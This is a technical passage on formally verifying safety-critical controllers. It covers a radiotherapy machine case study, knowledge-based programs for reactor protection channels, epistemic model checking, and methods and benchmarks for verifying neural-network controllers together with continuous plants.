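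At first the analyser found a counterexample in which the network lost a message and the beam stayed on. Nobody had written down the assumption that the network delivers every message, so Pernsteiner and colleagues added it as a premise.

Every premise then needed evidence. The evidence for the control software was an automatic proof covering every possible state and input event. For the industrial computer, a program examined the wiring of its logic. For the network, the hardwired relays and the moving parts, an expert wrote a dated document explaining what they had inspected and why it supported the premise. A tool checked that each document existed, but people still had to judge whether the evidence was good enough.

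The work uncovered several faults in the control software. A misspelled name would have prevented some error messages from reaching the operator. Another fault could have left the beam on while it pointed in the wrong direction. The software was supposed to treat 0° and 360° as the same angle, but it also treated 160° and 200° as the same. The hospital's engineers had already found this fault during the first production run. They told the researchers only that there was a problem with the angle, and the verifier then produced an example of it.

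One finding illustrates Fetzer's point. Using the official documentation of the programming language, the verifier reported an error in a calculation that helps control the beam. The calculation was correct on the actual machine because a bug in the installed version of a software library cancelled out the error. The engineers hadn't known this, and if they had upgraded to a corrected version of the library, the beam might have failed to turn off when it should.

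The researchers' own model also had one error. It included a relay in the industrial computer that would open if the couch was at the wrong angle. They discovered that this relay did not exist when they needed its number to attach evidence to it.

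## What changes when a controller's rules refer to what it knows?

A redundant channel in a reactor protection system occasionally has to leave service for a test. A sensible rule is that it may withdraw only if it knows that another channel is in service. A 1980s expert system would check this by looking up a stored fact in working memory, which might be out of date. In a knowledge-based program, "knows" has a stricter, mathematical meaning, under which a channel can know only what is true. This makes the rules easier to state, but we can no longer tell from a single run whether a controller is following them.

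### What it means for a channel to know something

The standard account comes from Fagin, Halpern, Moses and Vardi, and Halpern, in *A Note on Knowledge-Based Programs and Specifications*, gives a short version of it. Each agent, here a shutdown channel, has a local state that contains all the information it can use, such as its own status, its clock reading and any messages it has received. A system ℛ is a set of runs, and a point (r, m) is the moment m in the run r. Then:

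- Agent i knows φ at (r, m) if φ is true at every point of ℛ where i has the same local state as it has at (r, m).

Suppose channel B stays in service in one run and fails at step 3 in another, and channel A receives no messages in either. At step 5, A has the same local state in both runs, so it doesn't know that B is in service, even in the run where B is. If B instead sends a signal at every step while it is in service, and the signal arrives at once, A's local state at step 5 differs between the two runs, and A knows whether B is in service.

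We can also give A this knowledge by removing from ℛ the run in which B fails. The remaining run is unchanged, but A now knows something it didn't know before. What an agent knows at a given moment therefore depends on all the runs that could have happened.

Rules that refer to what a controller knows are circular. The set of runs determines what each channel knows, which determines what it does, which determines the set of runs. Halpern treats this circularity as an equation. Any system ℛ determines whether each knowledge condition is true in each local state, and filling in those truth values turns the knowledge-based program into an ordinary program P(ℛ). If the runs of P(ℛ) are exactly the runs in ℛ, then P(ℛ) is an implementation of the knowledge-based program.

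The equation for the reachable states, R = F(R), always has a least solution, because adding states to a set X can only add states to F(X). When rules refer to knowledge, adding runs to ℛ can take knowledge away from a channel and so change what the channel does. The equation for ℛ may therefore have one solution, several, or none.

### Two channels that exchange no messages

Two shutdown channels, A and B, both start in service. They share a clock and exchange no messages. The reactor is protected as long as at least one stays in service.

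Suppose each channel withdraws once it knows that the other is currently in service. At time 0, both are in service in every run, so each knows that the other is. Both therefore withdraw at the first step, leaving the reactor with no protection. What each channel knew was true when it acted, but stopped being true because the other withdrew at the same moment.

The designers might therefore make the rule look ahead. At the first step, each channel now withdraws exactly when it knows that the other will be in service at the next step. Each channel has only one possible local state at time 0, so an implementation only has to settle which channels withdraw, and we can try all four possibilities:

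| Guess | A knows B will be in service | B knows A will be in service | Does the guess follow the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither withdraws | yes | yes | No, both should withdraw |
| Only A withdraws | yes | no | Yes |
| Only B withdraws | no | yes | Yes |
| Both withdraw | no | no | No, neither should withdraw |

There are two implementations, and each keeps the reactor protected, but the designers have to choose the same one for both channels. If A's supplier builds the implementation in which A withdraws, and B's supplier builds the one in which B withdraws, both channels leave service.

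Now suppose A keeps this rule, but B's designers want a technician to service both channels on the same visit, so they make B withdraw exactly when it knows that A will be out of service at the next step. If A withdraws, B does too, so A should have stayed. If A stays, B does too, so A should have withdrawn. None of the four guesses works, so this program has no implementation. Each rule would work if the other channel never withdrew, so an engineer who reads the rules one at a time won't see the conflict.

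By Halpern's definition, a knowledge-based program satisfies a requirement if every run of every system that solves the equation satisfies it. A program without an implementation has no such runs, so it satisfies every requirement. A safety proof for a knowledge-based program is therefore useful only if someone has also shown that the program has an implementation.

### How a narrower model can be less safe

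With an ordinary controller, removing runs from the model never creates a violation, so a safety proof for an abstraction also covers the original system. Halpern credits Sanders with noticing that removing runs can create a violation when the program is knowledge-based.

The two channels can show this too. The rule is still that a channel withdraws once it knows the other is in service now, but this time one of the channels may be out of service from the start, and neither can see the other. There are three initial states: both in service, only A, and only B. A channel in service can never rule out that it is the only one, so it never withdraws, and the reactor is always protected. Then an engineer learns that both channels always start in service and deletes the other two initial states. Each channel now knows that the other is in service, so both withdraw and leave the reactor unprotected.

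Halpern argues that this is desirable, since an agent with more information should be able to act differently. That seems right as a design principle, but it means verification can no longer rely on the usual safeguard that adding runs to an abstraction cannot hide a fault. The extra runs can hide one by removing knowledge on which the real channels would act.

The safeguard applies again once the designers have fixed an implementation, because an implementation is an ordinary program. In the model with three initial states, the implementation is "never withdraw". It stays safe when the engineer deletes two of those states, although it no longer follows the rule. The system can become unsafe when somebody derives a new implementation from the same rule and the new assumption.

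### Guess, check and revise

To verify a knowledge-based program, we therefore find an implementation and then check it like any other controller. Al-Bataineh and van der Meyden (2010), in *Epistemic Model Checking for Knowledge-Based Program Implementation*, describe a way of doing this with an epistemic model checker, a tool that can check statements about what agents know:

1. Replace each knowledge condition with a guess, an ordinary test of what the agent has observed.
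2. Check that whenever the program uses the test, it is true exactly when the agent has the knowledge, given all the runs of the program with the guesses in it.
3. If this fails, study the counterexample, improve the guess and return to instruction 2.
4. When every test matches, check the safety requirements.

They applied this to a protocol for anonymous broadcasting, using the model checker MCK. Three agents each have a one-bit message that they may want to publish anonymously. In each round, every agent secretly contributes a 0 or a 1, and a cryptographic trick reveals only whether the number of 1s is odd (result 1) or even (result 0). The agents use three rounds to reserve slots and three more to send their messages. An agent sends in the slot it reserved unless it knows another agent reserved the same one.

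Al-Bataineh and van der Meyden looked for a test that tells an agent when it knows that exactly one agent has reserved a slot. The result for that slot must be 1, but three agents reserving it would also give 1, so the test needs a further condition. It took three guesses:

| Further condition | Situation that the guess missed |
|---|---|
| Another slot also has result 1 | Agents 1 and 3 reserve slot 3, and agent 2 reserves slot 1. Agent 1 sees that its own reservation has cancelled out, so two agents must have chosen slot 3, which leaves only one for slot 1. |
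| As above, or the agent reserved a different slot and its reservation cancelled out | An agent reserves nothing and sees result 1 for a slot. Only one of the other two can have reserved it, because two would give 0. |
| Another slot also has result 1, or the agent did not reserve this slot itself | None |

The tool also found a collision that no agent detects. If all three agents reserve slot 2 and all send a 1, the results of both the reservation and the transmission are odd, so each agent sees exactly what it would see if it alone had reserved the slot. The designers of Herbivore, a system based on this protocol, had written that a collision between an odd number of agents would show up when they sent their messages. Herbivore's messages carry a checksum that exposes most collisions, but not one between three identical messages.

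Agents can also learn more than a programmer might expect. Suppose all three reserve slot 1 and send 1, 1 and 0. The result is 0, so agent 1, which sent a 1, knows there was a collision. It also knows that exactly one of the others sent a 1, so it has learned part of what they sent even though the transmission failed. Al-Bataineh and van der Meyden overlooked this in their first guess about when an agent has received a 1.

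These checks were slow for such a small system. Al-Bataineh and van der Meyden (2010), in *Abstraction for Epistemic Model Checking of Dining Cryptographers-based Protocols*, report that checking one requirement of the final three-agent program took up to 7,400 seconds, about two hours. With four agents, MCK ran out of memory on a computer with 16 gigabytes. They then proved by hand that a trusted go-between could replace the cryptography in the model without changing what any agent knows about the messages and reservations. The proof had to show that the original and simplified models match in both directions, because adding or removing runs could have changed the agents' knowledge. With the simplified model, checking each requirement for five agents took 18 to 33 minutes.

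In *Epistemic Model Checking of Atomic Commitment Protocols with Byzantine faults*, Al-Bataineh (2017) used the same procedure for database transactions whose coordinator may send false messages to the participants.

### When a tool can find the implementation itself

If the knowledge conditions concern only the present and every agent knows the time, the circularity disappears. What an agent knows at time m then depends only on the states possible at time m, which depend only on earlier actions. A tool can start from the initial states, work out what each agent knows, apply the resulting actions, and repeat for the next moment.

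Huang and van der Meyden (2013), in *Symbolic Synthesis of Knowledge-based Program Implementations with Synchronous Semantics*, prove that under these conditions a program of limited length has exactly one implementation, apart from different ways of writing the same tests. They extended MCK to construct that implementation automatically. The rule about whether the other channel is currently in service meets the conditions, but the rule that refers to the next step doesn't.

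The cost depends heavily on what the agents remember. There are three common definitions of a local state:

- With observation-only memory, it contains what the agent observes now.
- With clock memory, it also contains the time.
- With perfect recall, it contains everything the agent has observed since the start.

Huang and van der Meyden tried clock memory and perfect recall on a ring of three agents that keep track of the highest-numbered agent still running. Any of the agents may crash. With clock memory, MCK built an implementation for ten steps in 36 seconds. With perfect recall, eight steps took more than seven hours, and nine steps took more than ten hours.

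When conditions refer to the future, an implementation may not exist. Huang and van der Meyden cite a proof by Fagin and colleagues that deciding whether one exists is PSPACE-complete for observation-only memory and a finite model. The algorithm guesses an implementation from an exponentially large set and then verifies it, so it may be impractical.

A more recent application is closer to protection channels because its agents must agree on a decision even though some of them may crash. In the FloodSet protocol, each agent repeatedly sends the others every value it has seen. If up to t agents may crash, the agents wait for t + 1 rounds and then all choose the lowest value. In *Model Checking and Synthesis for Optimal Use of Knowledge in Consensus Protocols*, Alpturer, Huang and van der Meyden (2025) used MCK to find that three agents, two of which may crash, can safely decide after two rounds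 instead of three.

This is because two surviving agents can disagree only if one has received a value that the other hasn't. That requires a different agent to crash in every round, just after passing the value to only some of the others. Two such crashes leave only one agent, so disagreement is impossible. The tool could check only small numbers of agents, but Alpturer and colleagues also proved by hand that n agents never need more than n − 1 rounds if at least n − 1 of them may crash.

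### The price of a perfect memory

Even for an ordinary finite program, checking what agents know can be much harder than checking what they do. *Model Checking Knowledge and Linear Time*, by Engelhardt, Gammie and van der Meyden, gives results for requirements about single runs. These requirements may use "until", as in "the channel stays in service until the test begins", and some also use common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

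| What agents remember | Requirements may include | Difficulty for finite models |
|---|---|---|
| Current observation, with or without the time | Until, common knowledge | PSPACE-complete |
| Everything, with only one agent | Until, knowledge | PSPACE-complete |
| Everything, if agents communicate only by broadcasting to all | Until, common knowledge | PSPACE-complete |
| Everything, with two or more agents | Until, knowledge, but not common knowledge | Decidable, but non-elementary |
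| Everything, with two or more agents | Until, common knowledge | Undecidable |

Van der Meyden and Shilov proved the last two results. Non-elementary means that no fixed number of stacked exponentials bounds the computation required. To check what A knows, a tool has to track the set of states that A considers possible, and a model with ten states has 1,024 such sets. To check what A knows about what B knows, the tool may have to track sets of those sets, and there are 2¹⁰²⁴ of them, or about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸. Each further layer of knowledge about knowledge can add another exponential.

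When requirements can also use "until", common knowledge makes the problem undecidable because it connects any number of runs. A fact is common knowledge only if it is true at every point that can be reached through a chain in which each point looks the same as the next to at least one agent. Suppose each run spells out two successive tapes of a Turing machine, one cell per step, and A sees one tape while B sees the other. A second run that looks the same to B can contain the tape B saw and the one after it. A third run that looks the same to A as the second can add the next tape, so a long enough chain can represent an entire computation. "Until" lets the requirement cover runs of any length, and therefore tapes of any length. Van der Meyden and Shilov found that without "until" the problem is only PSPACE-complete, even with common knowledge.

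The PSPACE-complete cases are also harder than their classification suggests. Checking a fixed requirement that doesn't refer to knowledge takes time proportional to the size of the model. Engelhardt and colleagues show that when the requirement refers to knowledge and agents have perfect recall, checking it can be PSPACE-hard in the size of the model, even for one agent. This difficulty remains even if every state has already been listed, whereas in Bylander's results it came from short rules that describe enormous graphs.

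No real channel stores everything it has observed, so a designer can define a protection channel's local state as the contents of its actual memory and its clock, which avoids the worst cases in the table. Assuming perfect recall is still useful in security, where an attacker may remember a great deal, and for finding the most an agent could infer.

### Programs that reason while they run

A controller could also evaluate its knowledge conditions itself, instead of relying on tests that an engineer worked out beforehand. Lang and Zanuttini study this in *Knowledge-Based Programs as Plans* for a single agent that tracks the set of states it considers possible, updating the set after each action and sensor reading. The conditions concern only what the agent knows now, so there is no circularity. The program is a valid plan if it always finishes and the agent's final knowledge always satisfies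 the goal, such as knowing that a valve is closed.

Verifying a plan written as an ordinary program without loops is in coNP, the class of problems for which a proposed counterexample is easy to check. If the conditions in a loop-free program refer to what the controller knows, verification is Π₂ᵖ-complete. Problems in Π₂ᵖ ask whether for every choice of some values there is a suitable choice of others, and most complexity theorists think the complete ones are harder than any problem in coNP. If the program may contain loops, verification is EXPSPACE-complete, even if there is only one loop and the program is known to finish.

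Loops make such a difference because the set of possible states acts as a huge memory. With n facts there are 2^(2ⁿ) − 1 non-empty sets of states, so three facts give 255. Lang and Zanuttini construct a short program that goes through all of these sets one by one before it stops. With ten facts, the rules that counted in binary stopped after 1,023 firings. This program, with ten facts and some auxiliary variables, takes about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ steps.

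Every knowledge-based program of this kind can be unfolded into an ordinary program that does the same thing, but the ordinary program may be exponentially longer. Zanuttini, Lang and colleagues show that the shorter program must do more computation while it runs. Evaluating a single knowledge condition can be as hard as any problem in NP. A reactor protection system has to respond within a fixed processing cycle, so its designers have good reason to do the reasoning in advance and install the ordinary program if it fits in the controller's memory.

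## Can a neural-network controller be checked together with a continuous plant?

In US commercial reactors, AI tools handle documents and do not operate plant controls. Researchers are testing AI control on PUR-1, a small research reactor at Purdue University in Indiana. Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026) describes how computers in Idaho adjusted the reactor's power by sending instructions for moving an auxiliary control rod. Nobody at the site moved a control rod by hand. The team started with an automatic control loop, then added a reinforcement learning model, which learns from the results of its own actions. A related Purdue project led by Chatzidakis (2026) aims to validate semi-autonomous control through experiments on the same reactor.

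Prometheus, a larger project, is still at an early stage. Idaho National Laboratory (2026) announced in February that Prometheus would use AI to design, license, build and operate reactors "with human-in-the-loop workflows". A month earlier, according to the trade magazine POWER, the laboratory's director had told Congress that AI would operate the Prometheus reactor "with minimal human intervention". These descriptions leave the operator's role unclear. Nuclear Engineering International later reported that the project had 32 partners and had been selected for a government award, but that the funding was still being negotiated.

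At PUR-1, the reactor's own safety systems could always override the learned model, so the safety argument didn't depend on it. Proving that a learned controller itself keeps a reactor safe requires a model of the plant, which VTT's checks of control logic did not.

### Why weights can't be read like rules

Most of the computation for a neural network happens before it is used, as it does for a knowledge-based program that engineers have unfolded into ordinary tests. Training sets the network's weights, the numbers it uses to turn inputs into outputs. Each response then takes a fixed number of simple operations. The network isn't a knowledge-based controller, because it has no explicit store of facts and rules.

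A typical network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant, and applies a simple function to the total. A common choice is ReLU(z), which is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise.

The rule-based reactor with a disconnected switch was easy to prove safe because only one rule could add (temperature 3), and that rule needed a flag that nothing could set. A neural network has no such rule from which to start a proof. A single weight usually has no meaning by itself, and each output may depend on almost all the weights. Very different weights can also produce the same behaviour. For example, if we add two units that both compute ReLU(x) and subtract one from the other, the network's output doesn't change, but there are two more units to explain.

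*Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino et al., 2026) lists this lack of interpretability among the main weaknesses of learned robot controllers, along with poor performance in unfamiliar situations and vulnerability to inputs designed to mislead them. But a trained network is still an exact formula, so a tool can prove statements about it even if nobody can explain its weights.

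### How 300 units give 2³⁰⁰ patterns

For a given input, each ReLU unit is either active and passes on its total, or inactive and outputs 0. Once we know which units are active, the whole network reduces to a linear formula. Linear programming, a standard method, can then quickly check whether any input that activates exactly those units leads to a forbidden output.

The difficulty is the number of patterns. A network with 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰ of them, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Many of these patterns can never occur. If the network has five inputs and six layers of 50 units, each layer can cut a region of the input space into at most about 2.4 million pieces, so there are at most about 2 × 10³⁸ regions in total, which is still far too many to check one at a time.

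*Reluplex* (Katz and colleagues, 2017), an early landmark, studied networks of exactly this size. It proved that deciding whether any input in a given range leads a ReLU network to an output in a given range is NP-complete. The problem is in NP because linear programming can efficiently check a given pattern of active units.

To see why it is hard, let each input stand for a variable in a 3SAT formula, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Each clause of the formula requires at least one of three conditions to be true. The expression 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c) checks a clause, because it is 1 if at least one of a, b and c is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. To rule out fractional inputs, we can use ReLU(2x − 1) + ReLU(1 − 2x), which for an input x between 0 and 1 equals 1 only if x is 0 or 1. If we require all these expressions to equal 1, a suitable input exists exactly when the formula can be true.

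Katz and colleagues tested their method on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. An experimental version used 45 networks, each with 300 ReLU units, to choose one of five options: no turn needed, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The inputs included the distance, direction and speed of the other aircraft. One requirement was that a network must not output "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching. Their tool avoided trying every pattern by considering a unit's two cases separately only when necessary. It proved this requirement for 42 of the networks.

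This check covered the networks' advice in single situations, but not what happens when the aircraft then turns, the situation changes and the network gives new advice.

### Calculating bounds instead

Bound propagation calculates a range for each unit, layer by layer, instead of listing patterns. The simplest version, interval arithmetic, records only the smallest and largest values each unit could have.

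Suppose x lies between −1 and 1, and two units each compute ReLU(x). Each unit's value lies between 0 and 1. If the network subtracts one from the other, interval arithmetic puts the result between 0 − 1 and 1 − 0, or [−1, 1]. The actual result is always 0. The interval is too wide because interval arithmetic doesn't track that both units depend on the same x.

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain how a leading verifier preserves much of this information. If a unit's total z can range from a negative number ℓ to a positive number u, the verifier encloses the unit between two straight lines:

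αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − ℓ)/(u − ℓ)

Here α can be any number from 0 to 1, and the verifier adjusts it to get the best result. Because the bounds are formulas in z rather than fixed numbers, the verifier can substitute them layer by layer back to the inputs, combining terms along the way.

In the example, the upper line is (x + 1)/2, and with α = ½ the lower line is x/2. The difference between the two units is therefore at most (x + 1)/2 − x/2 = ½, and at least −½. This range is half as wide as the one from interval arithmetic, but still not exact.

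Splitting the range at 0 removes the remaining error. Both units equal x when x is between 0 and 1, and both equal 0 when x is between −1 and 0, so their difference is 0 in either case.

| Method | Bounds on ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) |
|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | −1 to 1 |
| Linear bounds | −½ to ½ |
| Linear bounds, range split at 0 | exactly 0 |

In branch-and-bound, the verifier calculates bounds for each region of inputs. If the bounds prove the requirement, it discards the region. Otherwise it looks for a counterexample, and if it finds none, it splits the region in two and repeats the process on each half. It can split the widest dimension or the one that seems to contribute most to the uncertainty. Li and colleagues report that a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of regions at once.

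The method works well when most regions need little splitting, but halving the range of each of five inputs ten times would give 2⁵⁰ regions, or about 10¹⁵. If time runs out before the check finishes, the result is inconclusive.

### Closing the loop

To check a controller together with its plant, the tool has to follow the effects of each output. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, describe one step of such a system as

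next x = x + (F(x) + B·u(x) + ε)·δ

where x is the state of the plant, F(x) is how fast it changes by itself, u(x) is the network's output, B determines how that output affects the plant, ε is a disturbance and δ is the length of the step.

In a version of the toy reactor with a neural-network controller, the temperature x can be any real number, and the safety limit is still 3. At each step, a disturbance adds between 0 and 0.5 units of heat, and a single-unit network pushes in the rods, which lower the temperature by ReLU(x − 1). The next temperature is therefore x + heat − ReLU(x − 1).

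Suppose the reactor starts anywhere between 0 and 2. If x is at least 1, the next temperature is 1 plus the new heat, so it is at most 1.5. If x is below 1, the rods do nothing and the next temperature is below 1.5. The reactor is clearly safe, but interval arithmetic can't prove it:

| Step | Temperatures that can occur | Interval arithmetic | Linear bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 |
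| 1 | 0 to 1.5 | −1 to 2.5 | 0 to 1.5 |
| 2 | 0 to 1.5 | −2.5 to 3 | 0 to 1.5 |
| 3 | 0 to 1.5 | −4.5 to 3.5 | 0 to 1.5 |

Interval arithmetic allows the highest temperature to occur with the rods out, even though the rods are furthest in when the reactor is hottest. This error grows in the next step and produces a false alarm at step 2. The linear bounds preserve the connection between temperature and rod position. Because ReLU(x − 1) is at least x − 1, the next temperature is at most x + 0.5 − (x − 1) = 1.5. Because ReLU(x − 1) is at most x/2 on this range, the next temperature is at least x/2, which is never negative.

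With hundreds of units and several plant variables, the linear bounds aren't exact either, but the method remains sound. Xie and Alanwar (2026) prove this in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* by induction over the steps. If the set computed at one step contains every reachable state, so does the set computed at the next. Their tool returns PROVEN if these sets establish the requirement and UNKNOWN otherwise, which may only mean that the sets are too large.

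### How the sets grow

Error can come from the shape used to enclose a set of states, as well as from losing the connections between variables. Suppose a plant has two variables, and each step rotates its set of possible states by 45 degrees without making it larger. If a tool starts with an upright square and encloses the rotated set in an upright box after each step, the box's sides grow by a factor of √2 each time. After 20 steps, they are 1,024 times as long as they should be. This is called the wrapping effect. Tools can reduce it by using shapes with slanted sides, but more complicated shapes take more computation.

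Approximating curved functions is a third source of error. Most tools that handle nonlinear plants replace them with Taylor polynomials, which are very accurate near one point, but the tool needs a polynomial that is accurate across an entire set. Xie and Alanwar give the example of 1/(1 + 25x²) for x between −1 and 1. With a polynomial of degree 10, the Taylor method's bounds are about 30 million times wider than necessary, and higher degrees make them even wider. Chebyshev polynomials, which fit the function across the whole range, give bounds only 1.3 times wider than necessary.

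The same problem arises when a controller blends smoothly from one mode to another. The more sharply it switches, the narrower the range of states over which a Taylor polynomial works, and the range is narrowest at the switch. In Xie and Alanwar's experiments, replacing Taylor polynomials with Chebyshev polynomials changed some results from UNKNOWN to PROVEN. The replacement makes no difference if the plant and controller are already described by polynomials.

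These calculations may also miss what happens between steps. For example, a temperature could rise above its limit and fall back before the next step. Xie and Alanwar's proofs apply to the step-by-step model. Extending them to a plant that changes continuously requires two more bounds, one on the error from dividing time into steps and one on the states between steps.

The controller also reads sensors that may be wrong. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) assumes that the controller's estimate of the state can be off by any amount up to a fixed limit, and looks for the sequence of errors and disturbances that is worst for safety. One example is an aircraft on a taxiway, where a network estimates the aircraft's position from the images of a camera on its wing. Such a proof holds only if the real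 errors stay within the assumed limit. They are more likely to stay within a larger limit, but safety is then harder to prove because the controller has to cope with larger errors.

Lin and colleagues calculate which states can lead to a failure instead of enclosing the states in simple shapes. This avoids much of the error that builds up in other methods. Such calculations usually divide the state space into a grid, which creates a new form of state explosion. With 100 values per variable, going from three variables to twelve increases the number of grid points from a million to 10²⁴.

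### Searching backward through a network

A tool can also start from the unsafe states and work backward, as in the original toy example. This is harder with a network because ReLU turns every negative number into 0, so an output of 0 could have come from infinitely many inputs.

Disturbances complicate the search further. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes states that may lead to a given set from states that must lead to it whatever the disturbance. Proving that the plant avoids danger means showing that no initial state may lead to an unsafe one, which requires a set that contains all the "may" states and perhaps others. Proving that the plant reaches a goal requires a set that contains only "must" states, even if it leaves some out. The paper's algorithm combines these backward searches with a forward one, and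 it outperformed existing methods on the paper's test problems.

### Why 50 safe steps are not enough

These step-by-step calculations all stop at a chosen time, so, like bounded model checking, they can't rule out a later fault. At ten steps per second, 50 steps cover only five seconds of operation, whereas a power reactor may run for more than a year without a break.

For some tasks a finite horizon is sufficient. An aircraft, for example, only has to avoid a collision until the other aircraft has passed.

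Sometimes a finite calculation covers every later step. In the toy reactor, calculating one step showed that every temperature between 0 and 2 leads to one between 0 and 1.5, which is inside the original range. This proves that the range from 0 to 2 is an inductive invariant. The method works only if the set the tool computes eventually fits inside an earlier one. If approximation errors make the sets grow at every step, as they did here with interval arithmetic, this may never happen, even if the plant is safe.

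### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate is the counterpart of an inductive invariant for a plant that changes continuously. It is a function B that assigns a number to every state. The region where B(x) is at least 0 has to contain all the initial states and no unsafe ones. The remaining condition ensures that the plant cannot leave this region. Since continuous time has no next step, the condition concerns the rate at which B changes:

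dB/dt ≥ −αB(x) wherever B(x) ≥ 0

Here α is a positive constant. B may fall quickly while it is large, but must fall more and more slowly as it approaches 0. After time t, B is at least its initial value times e^(−αt), which is never negative.

Suppose the temperature in the toy now changes continuously at the rate q − ReLU(x − 1), where the heating rate q varies between 0 and 0.5. We can try B(x) = 2 − x, which is at least 0 exactly when the temperature is at most 2. B changes at the rate ReLU(x − 1) − q, which is always at least (x − 1) − 0.5 = x − 1.5. The condition with α = 1 requires only that this rate be at least x − 2. So if the temperature starts at or below 2, it stays there forever, and proving this requires no time steps or horizon and accumulates no errors.

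The choice B(x) = 1.2 − x fails. When the temperature is 1.2, the rods cool the reactor at a rate of only 0.2, but the heating rate can be 0.5, so the temperature can rise out of the region.

As with other invariants, finding a suitable function is usually harder than checking one, so researchers often train a second neural network to serve as B. If a verifier finds a state where this network violates the conditions, they add the state to the training data and retrain the network. A badly trained network can't cause a false proof, because the verifier must still confirm that it meets the conditions.

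Checking these networks requires bounds on how steeply B rises and falls as well as on its value. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) extends linear bounds to cover both. The method divides the state space into triangles, or their higher-dimensional equivalents. For each one, it proves the conditions, finds a violation, or splits the triangle along its longest edge and tries again. Most of the splitting happens where B or the condition on its rate of change is close to 0.

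They compared this with dReal, a solver that works with the exact nonlinear conditions:

| Units per layer | Regions examined | Linear bounds | dReal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64, 64 | 1,432 | 1.7 seconds | 635 seconds |
| 64, 64 | 3,554 | 5.8 seconds | 1,820 seconds |
| 64, 64 | 25,446 | 25 seconds | timed out |
| 128, 256, 128 | 9,142 | 145 seconds | timed out |
| 64, 64 | 3,026,098 | 2,147 seconds | no result |

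Each row is a different plant, and the new method proved the conditions everywhere in all five. The last network has the same number of units as the first but took almost 1,300 times as long to check, so the difficulty depends heavily on the plant as well as the size of the network.

Vertovec and colleagues check a control barrier function, which proves less than the certificate for the toy example. It shows that in every state of the region, some available action keeps the plant inside, but not that a particular controller chooses such an action. To use the result, engineers need either a separate proof about the controller or a filter that replaces its unsafe actions.

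### What the tools can handle

The annual ARCH-COMP competition provides standard test problems for tools that check a network and a plant together. Akinwande and colleagues ran several tools on 12 problems from the 2025 competition, after converting the continuous plants to step-by-step models. Their own tool, CLIPPER, applies branch-and-bound to the whole loop. It can split the set of plant states at any step, not just at the start, and can split a unit of the network into its active and inactive cases. CORA, an established tool, uses more flexible shapes than CLIPPER's boxes to represent sets of states. OVERTVerify translates the plant and the network into one large optimisation problem.

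| Problem | Plant variables | Steps | CLIPPER | CORA | OVERTVerify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 50 | 0.5 s | 60.4 s | 111 s |
| Unicycle | 4 | 50 | 79.1 s | 13.3 s | 16,348 s |
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | 3.5 s | inconclusive | not supported |
| Navigation 1 | 4 | 30 | 865.1 s | 265.1 s | not supported |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | inconclusive | inconclusive | not supported |
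| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | inconclusive | inconclusive | not supported |

No tool was best on every problem. CORA was faster on the unicycle and navigation problems, probably because the vehicle's turns rotate the set of states and CLIPPER's boxes suffer from the wrapping effect. But CORA gave no conclusive result for attitude control.

In four of the 12 problems, the stated requirement is false, so no tool could prove it. CLIPPER proved six of the remaining eight, and no other tool solved a problem that CLIPPER couldn't. No tool solved the other two, which were the quadrotor problem, with 12 variables, and the spacecraft docking problem, with only four. The largest plants that any tool proved safe had six variables.

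For comparison, a standard simplified model of a reactor core has seven variables, one for the number of neutrons and six for the groups of fission products that release delayed neutrons. Including temperature, coolant flow or control rod position would add more. A proof may still be possible, since a suitable barrier certificate may need only a few of these variables, but these tools are unlikely to handle a detailed plant model unless it is simplified first.

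The networks are small too. Each ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 weights, and the largest network in Vertovec and colleagues' experiments, a certificate rather than a controller, has about 66,000. Kimi K2, a language model that Moonshot released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, roughly 15 million times as many as that certificate. Faster computers alone cannot close a gap that large, although tools that examine a network by itself can handle larger networks than tools that check the whole loop.

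A controller that moves a few rods may not need close to a trillion parameters. If engineers did use a language model, its dependence on earlier text would be an obstacle as well as its size. The controllers in these test problems respond only to the plant's current state, but a language model's output also depends on what it has already read and written, so all of that text would have to be part of the state.

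## What assurance is left when the full check cannot finish?

A breadth-first search that runs out of memory after 40 complete layers has still proved that no run of the model becomes unsafe within 40 steps. Bounded model checking gives the same kind of guarantee. To learn anything about longer runs, engineers can test the real controller, simulate a model of it many times, or add a simpler device that steps in before a breach. These methods support different claims:

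| Method | What a good result supports | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search up to k steps | The model has no breach within k steps | A breach at step k + 1 |
| Testing without a failure | Failures are probably rarer than some limit | Rarer failures, or inputs unlike the tests |
| Random simulation | The probability of a breach is close to the estimate | Breaches too rare to show up |
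| A verified backup controller | No breach, whatever the main controller does | A fault in the backup, the sensors or the plant model |

### How many tests are enough?

A demand is an occasion on which a protection system has to act. If the system fails on a proportion p of independent demands, it passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below p, we need so many tests that a system with rate p would pass them all at most one time in 20:

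(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small.

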